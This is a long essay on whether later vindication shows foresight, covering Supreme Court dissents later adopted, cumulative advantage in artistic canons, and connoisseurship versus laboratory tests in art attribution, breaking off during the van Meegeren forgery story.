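An appeal judge who disagrees with her court's decision can publish a dissent, and sometimes the court overturns the decision years later and adopts her view. Lawyers then credit her with foresight, although any test that treats the court's rulings as correct would have marked her wrong when she dissented. Charles Evans Hughes, a Chief Justice of the United States, called a dissent an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day". An assessor could score judges by listing each one's dissents, waiting a few decades and counting how many the court had adopted.

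### Four dissenters who won in the end

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that made railways carry black and white passengers in separate carriages. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented alone, writing that "our constitution is color-blind". In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), 43 years after Harlan's death, a unanimous Court ruled against segregated schools, and the *New York Times* wrote that his words had in effect become the law of the land.

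Oliver Wendell Holmes lived to see some of his dissents become law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the majority struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours, and Holmes objected that the Constitution did not adopt any economic theory. Twelve years later, he took part in the decision that upheld an Oregon law on factory hours and in effect abandoned *Lochner*.

Louis Brandeis dissented in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), in which federal agents had tapped a bootlegging ring's telephones without entering anyone's property. The majority held that this was not a search. Brandeis thought the Constitution protected privacy against new inventions as well as break-ins, and the Court adopted much the same view in *Katz v. United States* (1967).

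In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the Court let a school expel two Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag. Harlan Fiske Stone alone dissented. Only three years later, in *West Virginia Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court adopted the substance of his dissent, according to *Division of Opinion in the Supreme Court* (ZoBell, 1959).

### White and Rehnquist on abortion

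Most readers today are glad that these four dissenters prevailed, so it is easy to treat the later rulings as proof of their good judgment. By that standard, Byron White and William Rehnquist also showed good judgment when they dissented from *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which recognised a right to abortion. They thought the Constitution left the matter largely to the states, and the Court agreed when it overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022).

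People who think *Roe* was right will say that the Court made a mistake in *Dobbs* in 2022 and that White and Rehnquist deserve no credit for anticipating it. But they are judging the dissents by their own view of the law, and could have done so in 1973. The later ruling is evidence that the dissents were right only if later courts are right more often than earlier ones, which assumes that such questions have right answers. Without that assumption, *Dobbs* shows only that White and Rehnquist anticipated what the Court would do.

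Whether a dissent counts as a success also depends on when it is assessed. In 1983, Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in another abortion case and proposed that courts strike down a restriction only if it placed an "undue burden" on the woman. The Court adopted her test in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which kept the core of *Roe*, and White and Rehnquist dissented again. An assessor in 2000 would have counted O'Connor's dissent as a success and White's and Rehnquist's as failures. *Dobbs* overturned *Casey* as well as *Roe*, so an assessor in 2023 would have reversed those results.

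### Harlan on the Chinese

Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* also contains a passage that few people quote. Gabriel Chin points out in *The Plessy Myth* (1996) that the paragraph after the one about equality begins, "There is a race so different from our own". Harlan meant the Chinese, whom American law did not allow to become citizens. He complained that a Chinese man could ride in a carriage with white passengers while black citizens could not.

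Chin argues that this was more than a slip, because Harlan's votes on Chinese immigrants show a similar attitude. In *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), six justices held that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was a citizen, and Harlan was one of two dissenters. Ten years earlier, the Court had allowed a Chinese resident to prove his right to re-enter the country after pirates stole his certificate. Harlan dissented, writing that the theft was the man's "misfortune".

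Gordon, in *Was the First Justice Harlan Anti-Chinese?*, replies that the evidence is ambiguous and that precedent and Harlan's idea of a judge's role often constrained him. This defends his votes to follow earlier rulings better than his vote in *Wong Kim Ark*, where six colleagues read the same Constitution differently. According to Tyler (2026), in *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship*, Harlan later said in a speech that he regretted that vote.

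Harlan's view of citizenship has not become law. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Barbara*, the Court upheld *Wong Kim Ark* and saw "no reason to depart from that view today", as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* reports. But the vote on the constitutional question was 5–4. The four justices in the minority would have denied constitutional citizenship to the children of temporary visitors and, in most of their opinions, to those of immigrants without legal status. They did not adopt Harlan's position, and Clarence Thomas claimed to be following *Wong Kim Ark*. Still, one more vote would have narrowed the ruling Harlan opposed, and an assessor who defined adoption loosely might have counted that as another success for him.

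Even the famous part of Harlan's *Plessy* dissent is hard to assess. Chin lists conservative judges and scholars who think a colour-blind Constitution forbids affirmative action, and liberal scholars who think Harlan's words, properly understood, support it. Both groups agree that history vindicated Harlan, but they disagree about what he was right about.

### Six out of 200 or two out of 20

If the court has adopted six of Judge Jana's 200 dissents and two of Judge Karl's 20, Jana will probably be more famous because there are three times as many success stories to tell about her. But the court adopted only 3 per cent of her dissents, compared with 10 per cent of Karl's.

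Karl may just have been lucky. If both judges had the same chance of success with each dissent, the best estimate of that chance would be 8 out of 220, or 3.6 per cent, and Karl would have about a one in six chance of at least two successes. To tell whether either judge has foresight, we also need to know how often the court adopts an ordinary dissent. If it adopts 1 per cent, luck would give Jana six or more successes 1.6 per cent of the time and Karl two or more 1.7 per cent of the time, so their records are about equally impressive. If it adopts 3 per cent, Jana has done exactly as well as chance would predict, and Karl would have about a one in eight chance of two or more successes.

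The share of Holmes's dissents that later became law depends on which dissents are counted. ZoBell reports that Holmes cast 173 dissenting votes in thirty years, and that fewer than a tenth of those dissents can be recognised in later law. In 1948 the lawyer Ben Palmer counted nine such dissents, which is 5 per cent of the 173 votes, or 13 per cent of the 70 cases in which Holmes wrote a dissenting opinion. Palmer's count is now too low, because the Court later adopted much of what Holmes and Brandeis had written about free speech.

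The chance rate is harder to establish. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* found that 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings up to the 2024 term had overturned an earlier decision. Some overturned several at once, and Pew's table of how long the overturned decisions had lasted covers 292. So the Court has overturned about 1 per cent of its decisions, and Holmes's 5 per cent looks good by comparison.

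But nobody can dissent from a unanimous decision, and the Court may be more likely to overturn a divided one. In the five terms from 1930 to 1934, about 14 per cent of decisions were divided. If that was typical and the Court overturned only divided decisions, it would have overturned about 7 per cent of them (1 per cent ÷ 0.14), and Holmes would have done no better than an average dissenter. The true chance rate probably lies between 1 and 7 per cent, so his record does not prove unusual foresight.

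*'The intelligence of a future day'*, which examined constitutional dissents in Australia's High Court from 1981 to 2003, found that direct reversals in favour of a dissenter are rare there too. Dissents succeed more often by a weaker measure, citation in a later majority opinion. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, the political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson studied 5,795 US Supreme Court dissents from 1937 to 2014 and found that 923 of them, or 16 per cent, had been cited without criticism in at least one later majority opinion. A citation may concern a minor point, so this figure is an upper limit on how many dissents the Court had adopted in any serious sense by then.

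People remember the dissents that later became law and forget the rest. Harlan wrote 316 dissenting opinions, and Chin thinks his reputation as "the great dissenter" rests largely on one of them. Scholars studying overruled precedents made a similar mistake. Spriggs and Hansford complained that nearly all earlier researchers had looked only at cases the Court overruled, without comparing them to cases it left alone.

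### Later courts and the presidents who choose them

Presidents choose justices partly for their views, so a dissent can become law because of an election. In *Jones v. Opelika* (1942), the Court held by one vote that cities could charge Jehovah's Witnesses a licence fee for selling religious literature. Wiley Rutledge then replaced James Byrnes, and the Court overruled the decision within a year. The dissenters may have had the better argument, but the overruling is poor evidence of that because it depended on a single appointment.

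*Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Spriggs and Hansford 2001) found that, in the terms from 1946 to 1995, the Court was more likely to overrule a precedent set by a Court with a different ideology. The justices were also less willing to overrule decisions that interpreted statutes, and more willing to overrule ones that the Court had already treated negatively. Cape and Kastellec found that the ideological distance between the middle justices of the old and new Courts or majorities predicted negative treatment of a precedent much better than the distance between the justices who wrote the opinions.

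Adler (2025) shows in *Still the Stare Decisis Court (At Least For Now)* that the Court has not overturned precedents more often since Amy Coney Barrett joined it in 2020. But every overruling since then with a clear political direction has been conservative, whereas the Court overruled precedents in both directions while Anthony Kennedy held the deciding vote. Schultz and Bourgault (2025) conclude that justices appointed by Republican presidents have been far more willing than those appointed by Democrats to reject constitutional precedents. A conservative dissent from the 1970s was therefore much more likely to become law after 2020 than a liberal one of the same quality.

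Later adoption of a dissent is better evidence when it comes from judges who had no political reason to agree with the dissenter. Stone was a Republican appointed by President Coolidge. Three Roosevelt appointees voted against him in the 1940 flag salute case and had changed their minds by 1943. Two new justices also sided with him, so appointments helped, but they don't explain why those three switched.

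### Dissents that bring about their own adoption

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect the weather, a dissenter can help make her own view the law. Baird and Jacobi (2009), in *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority*, argue that dissenting justices give lawyers hints about how to argue the next case. For example, a justice may suggest framing a dispute as a question about the powers of the states, which can split the existing majority. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, found that criticism from lawyers and lower courts was one of the best predictors of when the Court would depart from a precedent. A dissent gives those lawyers and judges criticisms to repeat.

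A dissenter who stays on the court can also vote on the issue again. Holmes, Stone and O'Connor all took part in the later cases, and O'Connor was one of three authors of the main opinion in *Casey*. Harlan and Brandeis were dead when the Court adopted their views, so their votes could not have helped.

A judge whose dissent influences later judges may have persuaded them with good reasons. Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, found that later Courts were more likely to cite and discuss well-crafted dissents. But Hinkle and Nelson found that dissents with more negative emotional words and more unusual words also had more influence. O'Connor's 1983 dissent had 55 negative emotional words, compared with an average of 27. Anger may help later judges remember an argument without making the argument better.

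ZoBell thought people credited dissenters with too much influence. He doubted that the Court of 1954 had needed Harlan's help to see that segregation was unconstitutional, and he noted that for at least two of Holmes's nine successful dissents, the later Court cited neither the dissent nor the case. These two may be the best evidence of foresight, because Holmes seems to have reached the Court's later position first without influencing it. But the later judges could have absorbed his argument from textbooks or colleagues and forgotten its source.

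The most persuasive dissents may never be published as dissents, because justices circulate drafts before they announce a decision, and a draft dissent that wins over enough colleagues becomes the majority opinion. Others lead the majority to moderate its ruling, so the published dissent looks like a failure even though it changed the law.

### Keeping score fairly

An assessor who uses adopted dissents as evidence of a judge's foresight should include all of the judge's dissents, decide in advance what counts as adoption, and compare the adoption rate with the rate expected by chance.

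The count should include dissenting votes without an opinion. Ideally, it should also include the judge's votes with the majority in divided cases, because a judge can be wrong in those cases too. Harlan wrote the 1895 opinion that gave Chinese residents returning from a trip abroad no more rights than newcomers, a view the Court has since abandoned. Even a full count will miss opinions that a judge chose not to publish. Brandeis completed several dissents but withheld them, possibly to avoid weakening the Court with minor disagreements, which may have improved his success rate.

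Anyone counting dissents that later became law has to decide what counts as adoption. GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) acknowledges that official lists of overruled cases differ because the Court does not always say when it is overruling one. The Court may also adopt a dissenter's principle in another case. Antonin Scalia dissented alone in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which upheld limits on the president's power to remove a special prosecutor. In June 2026, the Court widened that power in *Trump v. Slaughter* by overturning a 1935 precedent, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports. Shortly before the ruling, Reason (2026) had expected the majority to cite Scalia's dissent. Whether his dissent counts as adopted depends on whether the assessor is tracking decisions or principles.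 Legislatures can adopt dissents too, and Congress once enacted Justice Joseph Story's view 36 days after he dissented. An assessor who settles these questions after seeing the results can make almost any dissenter she favours look prophetic.

She also has to decide how long to wait. According to Pew Research Center, overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and 43 per cent had lasted at least 25 years. A 25-year limit would exclude the successes of Harlan, Brandeis, White and Rehnquist. With no limit, judges who died long ago would have an advantage over recent ones.

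The assessor should estimate the chance rate from other dissents in the same period and on the same subjects. Pew Research Center's figures imply that about 2 per cent of rulings on criminal procedure have overturned an earlier decision, compared with 0.3 per cent of rulings on judicial power, so a judge who dissents mostly in criminal cases will have more successes by luck. The period matters too, because the share of divided decisions rose from 11 per cent in the 1930 term to 76 per cent in the 1957 term. To allow for politics, the assessor can compare judges who hold similar views. If the Court of 2022 had adopted a tenth of all conservative dissents from the 1970s, Rehnquist would have to do better than one in ten before his success in *Dobbs* counted as evidence about him in particular.

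## How artistic canons form and what survival shows

Later readers can vindicate a poem, much as later courts can vindicate a dissent. Hume relied on this in his essay on taste, where he wrote that Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome, still had admirers in Paris and London two thousand years later. He thought authority or prejudice might make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but never everywhere or for long. If he was right, a poem's long survival in different countries is evidence of its merit.

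But a work can also survive because it was already famous. Teachers teach the books their own teachers taught, and publishers reprint the books that schools order. Readers in eighteenth-century London admired Homer partly because Roman schoolboys had studied him, and they could not read the Greek epics that nobody had kept copying. To judge how much survival shows about a work's quality, we need to know how much of that survival early success alone could produce.

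### Drawing balls from an urn

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that when a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery, the famous one usually gets most of the credit, which makes him more famous still. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have. It is a form of cumulative advantage, which can make one of two equally good works more famous than the other.

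Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each ball stands for a reader, and its colour shows which of two equally good novels that reader bought. Each new reader buys whatever a randomly chosen earlier reader bought.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn contains two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red two times out of three. After two draws there are four balls, and it is equally likely that one, two or three of them are red. This pattern continues, so when the urn contains 100 balls, every number of red ones from 1 to 99 is equally likely. One of the two novels will therefore have at least 90 per cent of the readers about a fifth of the time (20 of the 99 possibilities). If readers chose by tossing a coin, this would practically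 never happen.

Early draws matter far more than late ones. The first three draws are all red a quarter of the time, and in those cases red ends up with 80 per cent of the balls on average. Once the urn contains a thousand balls, three red draws in a row raise red's share by at most 0.3 percentage points. The shares settle, so a critic who arrived late would see a lasting preference for one novel and might look for the explanation in its prose.

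### Running history eight times

The urn shows what could happen, but in real life we see only one outcome. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine an argument with a Harry Potter fan who attributes the books' success to their merits, although eight publishers rejected the first one. To settle the argument, someone would have to rerun history several times from the day the first book came out.

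In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*) built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, they randomly divided visitors into nine groups. One group of about 1,400 saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, called worlds, had about 700 people each, who also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second the worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

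The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts. That share shows what people liked when they chose independently, which may differ from artistic merit.

In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, so popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less so. Success was also less predictable, which the researchers measured by averaging the differences in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. A song with 10 per cent of the downloads in one world, 4 per cent in another and 1 per cent in a third would have differences of 6, 9 and 3 points, which average 6. The differences between random halves of the independent group were smaller. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, where the download counts were harder to ignore.

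Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest. Salganik and Watts found similar results in a third experiment with 2,930 people, most of them aged 35 or over.

These results make it harder to rate judges by how much they agree or how well they predict success. People who could see the download counts seemed to agree more about which songs were good, but people in another world of the experiment agreed on different ones. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because buyers influence one another, which limits what even a skilled judge could predict. MCA Records spent $2.2 million making and marketing Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in its first three months. That failure may be weak evidence of how well the company's executives could judge a singer.

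### False popularity and slow recovery

Salganik and Watts (2008) went further in *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants. They reversed the download counts, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs the false counts were self-fulfilling, because songs that seemed popular gained real downloads. But the very best songs recovered over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the false counts had led them to songs they didn't like.

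Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the original data and found a possible reason for the recovery. They separated the decision to sample a song from the decision to download it after sampling. A song's popularity affected only the first decision. The share of listeners who downloaded a song after sampling it was about the same in every world.

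Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who sample song A download it, against 40 per cent for song B. In one world, 100 people sample A and 300 sample B, so A gets 60 downloads and B gets 120. In another world, the numbers of samples are reversed, so A gets 180 downloads and B gets 40. Ranking the songs by downloads gives a different winner in each world, but ranking them by downloads per sample puts A first in both.

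MIT News reports that the order in which the site listed songs may have caused as much of the unpredictability as the counts did, because people tend to pick whatever is at the top. This fits the second experiment, where popular songs moved up the list. It can't explain the first experiment, where the order was random but the worlds still differed more than the halves of the independent group did.

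Krumme told MIT News that the best songs would eventually rise, but that this could take a long time. If people sample the same two songs in proportion to their downloads so far, and early luck puts B ahead by 100 downloads to 10, A will typically catch up only when each has about 10,000 downloads. A world with 700 visitors ends long before that. Salganik welcomed the model but wanted more experiments to test its long-run predictions.

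Sellers can speed this up by choosing which songs to display. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, argue that under a display policy designed to maximise profit, showing people what others liked can identify hits without making the market much less predictable. Nobody arranges literature this way, and a novel, unlike the songs on the website, can go out of print. People then stop sampling it, and it can't catch up however good it is.

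### Impressionists in the library

Repetition may also affect the second decision by changing what people like. Psychologists have found that people often come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even when they don't remember having seen them, which is called the mere exposure effect. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, proposed that this effect helps famous paintings stay famous. In his account, readers come to like the paintings they see in books, which gives publishers a reason to reproduce them again.

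Cutting studied this using the collection of Impressionist pictures that the painter Gustave Caillebotte left to the French state when he died in 1894. After years of negotiation, the state took about half, and most of these now hang in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris. Cutting chose 66 pictures connected with the collection and matched each with another by the same painter, with a similar date and subject. Over 20 months, he and an assistant searched Cornell's libraries for the 132 images and found them 4,232 times in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, while a few others appeared only twice.

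When Cutting showed the pairs to 166 students, they preferred the more often reproduced picture 59 per cent of the time, although they claimed to recognise fewer than 3 per cent of the images. Children aged six to nine preferred it only 51 per cent of the time. In his last study, Cutting showed another class pictures for about two seconds each at the start of 21 lectures, with the less reproduced picture of each pair appearing four times and the other once. Afterwards the students preferred the more reproduced picture 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the same pairs in the first study.

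The last study is good evidence that exposure can change preferences, since eight seconds of looking cancelled the well-known pictures' advantage. It is weaker evidence about how the canon lasts. Books may reproduce the better pictures more often, and the students may have noticed that they were better. The children may have lacked the practice that Hume thought a judge needs. The two pictures in each pair were also by the same painter and probably similar in quality, so a little exposure may have been enough to change which one people preferred.

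### Kinkade and Millais

Seeing a picture repeatedly should make people like even bad paintings more if it only makes the picture familiar, but it should make them like bad paintings less if it helps them see what is in the picture. Meskin, Moore and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2013, which they describe in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* They used landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, a popular American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Over 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* Some saw each picture up to five times during their classes, and a control group saw the pictures only when rating them.

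The ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, appear in *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical paper that criticises the experiment.

| | Control group | Students who had seen the pictures in class |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

The fall for Kinkade was statistically significant, but the rise for Millais was not. Meskin and colleagues' explanation depends most on exposure having different effects on the two painters' scores, but they found no significant difference between those effects. Among the students who had seen the pictures in class, the Millais landscapes they had seen most often scored slightly lower than those they had seen once, though this could also be due to chance.

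*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* also objects that the researchers decided which paintings were bad, although the control group liked Kinkade more than Millais. This objection is weaker because the experiment was meant to test whether people's judgments improve with further looking. If they do, the control group's first impressions are a poor guide to which painter is better.

Cutting's reply, *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, raises the more serious problem that one bad painter can't represent all bad art. People may dislike Kinkade's paintings for reasons other than their quality, such as his style. Cutting wanted at least two bad painters and two good ones, all from the same period. He still accepted that exposure might work differently for good and bad art.

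Meskin and colleagues proposed using repeated exposure as a rough test of whether art is bad. While looking for paintings for a follow-up, they considered Armen Eloyan, whose work looks crude, though one critic thought the crudeness was deliberate. They dropped him because they liked his pictures more as they kept looking at them, which by their test meant he wasn't bad. But if researchers remove every supposedly bad painter they come to like, the painters who are left will confirm their theory.

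Later experiments suggest a smaller role for mere exposure. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) showed 87 people 32 abstract paintings three times each, then asked them to rate those paintings and 32 new ones. Repetition did not make people like the paintings more, and in another of Smith's experiments it made people find them less moving. Smith also cites reviews of earlier research in which the exposure effect was clear for polygons and Chinese characters, but real art seemed resistant to it.

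Timing may explain some of the difference from Cutting's results. Smith's participants gave their ratings within the same 20-minute session, while Cutting's students gave theirs 12 to 84 days after seeing the pictures. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* mentions that most studies of paintings left no delay between viewings, although a delay seems to strengthen the effect.

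How people engage with art may matter more than how often they see it. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, people with little experience of art came to like difficult portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after just becoming familiar with them. This would help explain why Hume's critic needs to compare works and think about them, and why posters alone may not keep a painting in the canon.

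### Entering the museum

Cutting did not think mere exposure was the main cause of a canon. He listed five other causes: early purchases by collectors, early entry into museums, publicity at the time, culling by curators, and later publicity from art historians. He thought quality probably mattered too, but left it out of his theory because he didn't know how to measure it.

Entering a museum seems to have greatly increased how often Caillebotte's pictures were reproduced. Those in the Musée d'Orsay appeared about 50 times each on average in Cornell's books, and the rest about 10 times. French officials may have taken the best ones. Students in Cutting's first study did slightly prefer the museum's pictures, but the preference disappeared once he allowed for how often books had reproduced them.

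Living artists face a similar barrier much earlier. In *Quantifying Reputation and Success in Art*, Fraiberger and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the exhibition histories of about half a million artists. They measured the prestige of galleries and museums by their position in a network that linked institutions showing the same artists. Artists who exhibited at prestigious institutions early in their careers usually kept that access for life. Those who started at the edge of the network dropped out more often, and few reached its centre.

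Cumulative advantage would produce this pattern, but so would talent-spotting, if the leading galleries recognise the best young artists and sign them first. Music Lab could separate luck from quality because the researchers assigned people to worlds at random, but nobody assigns young painters to galleries at random. An artist who starts outside the leading galleries and gives up after five years leaves no later work to compare.

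### What a survivor has proved

Survival is therefore a better guide to which works are worst than to how the best ones rank. Suppose a country publishes 1,000 novels in a decade, and people still read 38 of them a century later (the numbers are invented).

| Quality | Novels published | Chance of surviving | Survivors | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Good | 300 | 5% | 15 | 285 |
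| Poor | 600 | 0.5% | 3 | 597 |

A poor novel is very unlikely to survive, so a reader who picks one of the 38 surviving novels has a 92 per cent chance of avoiding a bad book, but only a 53 per cent chance of getting an excellent one. Four times as many excellent novels are forgotten as survive, so being forgotten does not prove that a novel was mediocre. Differences in fame among the 38 are partly due to early luck.

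Whether time weeds out dull works depends on people being free to abandon them. Visitors to Music Lab could leave a dull song after a few seconds and didn't have to download it. A dull classic on a school syllabus gets new readers every year because students are required to read it. Voluntary readers are better evidence of a book's quality, especially if they return to it after leaving school.

Hume's test is stronger when the ages and countries are independent of one another. A song that reached the top in one of the eight worlds may have been lucky, but a song that did so in all eight almost certainly had something listeners wanted. Athens, Rome, Paris and London count as fewer than four independent worlds, because each later city inherited Homer's reputation along with his poems. A work gives better evidence of merit when it wins admirers who have never heard that it is great, or when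 people return to it after long neglect, as they did to Caravaggio. Even a revival may begin with one influential admirer and then grow by cumulative advantage.

The same caution applies to critics and collectors who backed the surviving artists early. Caillebotte bought works by Cézanne, Degas, Manet, Monet, Pissarro, Renoir and Sisley, many of which others thought unsellable, and these seven now form the core of the Impressionist canon. His bequest put their pictures in a national museum, so he helped to bring about the success that makes him look foresighted, like a dissenter who persuades later judges. In Cutting's pairs, students preferred the picture from Caillebotte's collection 47.5 per cent of the time, which gives no sign that he chose better pictures than other collectors of the same painters did. The test couldn't show whether he had chosen the right painters, because every picture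 was by one of those seven or by Caillebotte himself.

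## Expert eye and laboratory in art attribution

Whether Renoir painted a particular picture that Caillebotte owned is a question of fact, whereas nobody can prove that Caillebotte collected the best painters of his time. For centuries, buyers who wanted to know who made a work of art had to rely on connoisseurship, the practice of attributing art by trained looking. Since the early twentieth century, scientists have been able to test some of these attributions, much as the key in Hume's cask tested the kinsmen's palates. Assessors can therefore judge connoisseurs at least partly by whether they were right.

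### Ears, hands and first glances

Giovanni Morelli, an Italian politician who had trained as a doctor, tried to turn this looking into a method in the 1870s. He reasoned that a painter's habits show most clearly in details that get little attention, such as ear lobes and fingernails. A pupil imitating his master takes care over composition and facial expressions, because buyers look at these, but draws ears as he always does. Morelli recorded the typical ears and hands of many Italian painters and compared them with those in doubtful pictures. The Dresden gallery had catalogued a sleeping Venus as a copy after Titian, but Morelli identified it as a lost work by Giorgione. Most scholars came to agree, though many now think that Titian finished it.

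Bernard Berenson, an American who made his name with lists of Italian Renaissance paintings, adopted Morelli's method and ranked the features by their usefulness. But he thought that a connoisseur needed a sense of quality above all, which comparing features such as ears cannot supply. He also had a financial reason to be generous in his attributions, because from 1912 he secretly received a share of the dealer Joseph Duveen's profits on Italian pictures.

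Max Friedländer, a German specialist in early Netherlandish painting, wrote that he could look at a picture and declare it a Memling at once, and that this certainty came from the impression of the whole, never from analysing its parts. The Dutch art historian Ernst van de Wetering (2008), in *Connoisseurship and Rembrandt's Paintings*, compares this to recognising a friend from a distance. But he notes that we have met the friend, while a connoisseur knows a dead painter only through other pictures that people have attributed to him. If some of those attributions are wrong, the connoisseur's idea of the painter's style will be wrong too.

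Anyone can check Morelli's reasoning by looking at the painted ear, but an assessor can judge Friedländer only by his results. Van de Wetering reports that only about half of Friedländer's attributions in his speciality have stood the test of time. The figure is rough because it depends partly on the opinions of later experts.

### What the laboratory can rule out

Laboratory tests examine the materials of a painting, and they are much better at excluding a maker than at identifying one.

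| Test | What it finds | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree rings | The year when a panel's newest surviving ring grew | Any painter who died before that year | A pupil, or a forger with an old panel |
| Pigments | Materials with a known date of invention | Any painter who died before the invention | Anyone who used the same paints |
| X-rays | Dense paint under the surface, including earlier versions | Often a straight copy, since copyists seldom change their minds | A pupil inventing his own composition |
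| Thread counts | The spacing of the threads in a canvas | Claims that conflict with the date of a matching canvas | Everyone who used the same roll |

To date an oak panel, an analyst measures the widths of its rings and looks for the same sequence in a regional record of dated oaks. Panel-makers usually cut off the outermost wood, so the analyst adds some years for the missing rings. The result is an estimate of when the tree was felled, and the paint may be centuries younger.

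Pigments can date the paint. Prussian blue dates from the early eighteenth century and titanium white from the early twentieth, so Rembrandt, who died in 1669, can't have used either, although a restorer may have added them later. Lead-tin yellow can be evidence of age, because painters stopped using it around 1750 and nobody identified it again until the 1940s. A nineteenth-century imitator is unlikely to have had any.

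A roll of canvas has its own pattern of closely and loosely spaced threads, which continues from one piece to the next. Two paintings with matching patterns probably came from the same roll, and so from the same workshop at about the same time.

Material tests don't distinguish a master from a pupil in the same workshop. Suppose a dealer has 100 pictures in Rembrandt's style, of which 40 are by Rembrandt, 40 by his pupils and 20 by later imitators. If material tests identify all 20 imitations, the chance that a remaining picture is by Rembrandt rises from 40 to 50 per cent. More of these tests won't raise it further, because Rembrandt and his pupils used the same wood, canvas and paint.

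Dates can occasionally rule out a particular pupil. In 2006 the curator Walter Liedtke attributed a *Girl in a Picture Frame* in Warsaw to Rembrandt's pupil Samuel van Hoogstraten, and Christopher Brown, another leading curator, agreed in a review the next year. Van de Wetering replied that the panel is poplar, a wood that Rembrandt is known to have used only around 1640, and that the picture is dated 1641. Paint samples showed that the inscription was not a much later addition. Van Hoogstraten was fourteen in 1641, and joined the workshop in 1642 at the earliest. This is a good case against Van Hoogstraten, but not against another pupil, Ferdinand Bol, who stayed in the workshop until around 1641. To exclude Bol, Van de Wetering had to rely on his eye. He argued that the girl seems to be moving forward, with her earring swinging and her sleeve in motion, and that Rembrandt was preoccupied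 with movement in those years, while his pupils' versions of the subject lack it.

### The forged Vermeer of 1937

In November 1937 Abraham Bredius, an 82-year-old former director of the Mauritshuis in The Hague, announced in the *Burlington Magazine* that he had found a new Vermeer. The painting was a forgery by the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, who had made it in the south of France on an old canvas after scraping off most of the original picture. The forgery showed Christ at supper with the disciples at Emmaus, and Bredius was inclined to call it Vermeer's masterpiece. The Boijmans museum in Rotterdam acquired it for more than half a million guilders.

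Bredius had recognised a real Vermeer, the *Allegory of Faith*, under another painter's name about forty years earlier. But scholars of his generation expected to find more religious pictures from Vermeer's youth, and van Meegeren forged one to fit that expectation. Friedländer described a similar effect on his own judgment, writing that if somebody offered him a still life by Frans Hals, he would imagine one and judge the real object by it, though he had never seen a still life by Hals. Krzyżagórska-Pisarek (2016), in *Corpus Rubenianum versus Rembrandt Research Project*, names leading figures from the Mauritshuis and the Rijksmuseum among those whom van Meegeren's forgeries deceived. Duveen's agents saw the *Emmaus* in Paris before the sale and cabled their firm that it was a fake. They were right when nearly all the professors were wrong, but the cable doesn't show how many real pictures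 they had also dismissed.

Van Meegeren's forgeries came to light by accident in 1945, when the Dutch police arrested him because another of his supposed Vermeers had reached Hermann Göring. Selling a national treasure to the enemy was a serious crime. He confessed that he had painted both that picture and the *Emmaus*, and made another "Vermeer" under guard to prove that he could. A commission under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans then examined the pictures. It found that van Meegeren had hardened the paint with a synthetic resin of phenol and formaldehyde, which nobody had made before the twentieth century. X-rays of his *Last Supper* also revealed a hunting scene underneath, the same scene as on a canvas that an Amsterdam dealer had sold him in 1940.

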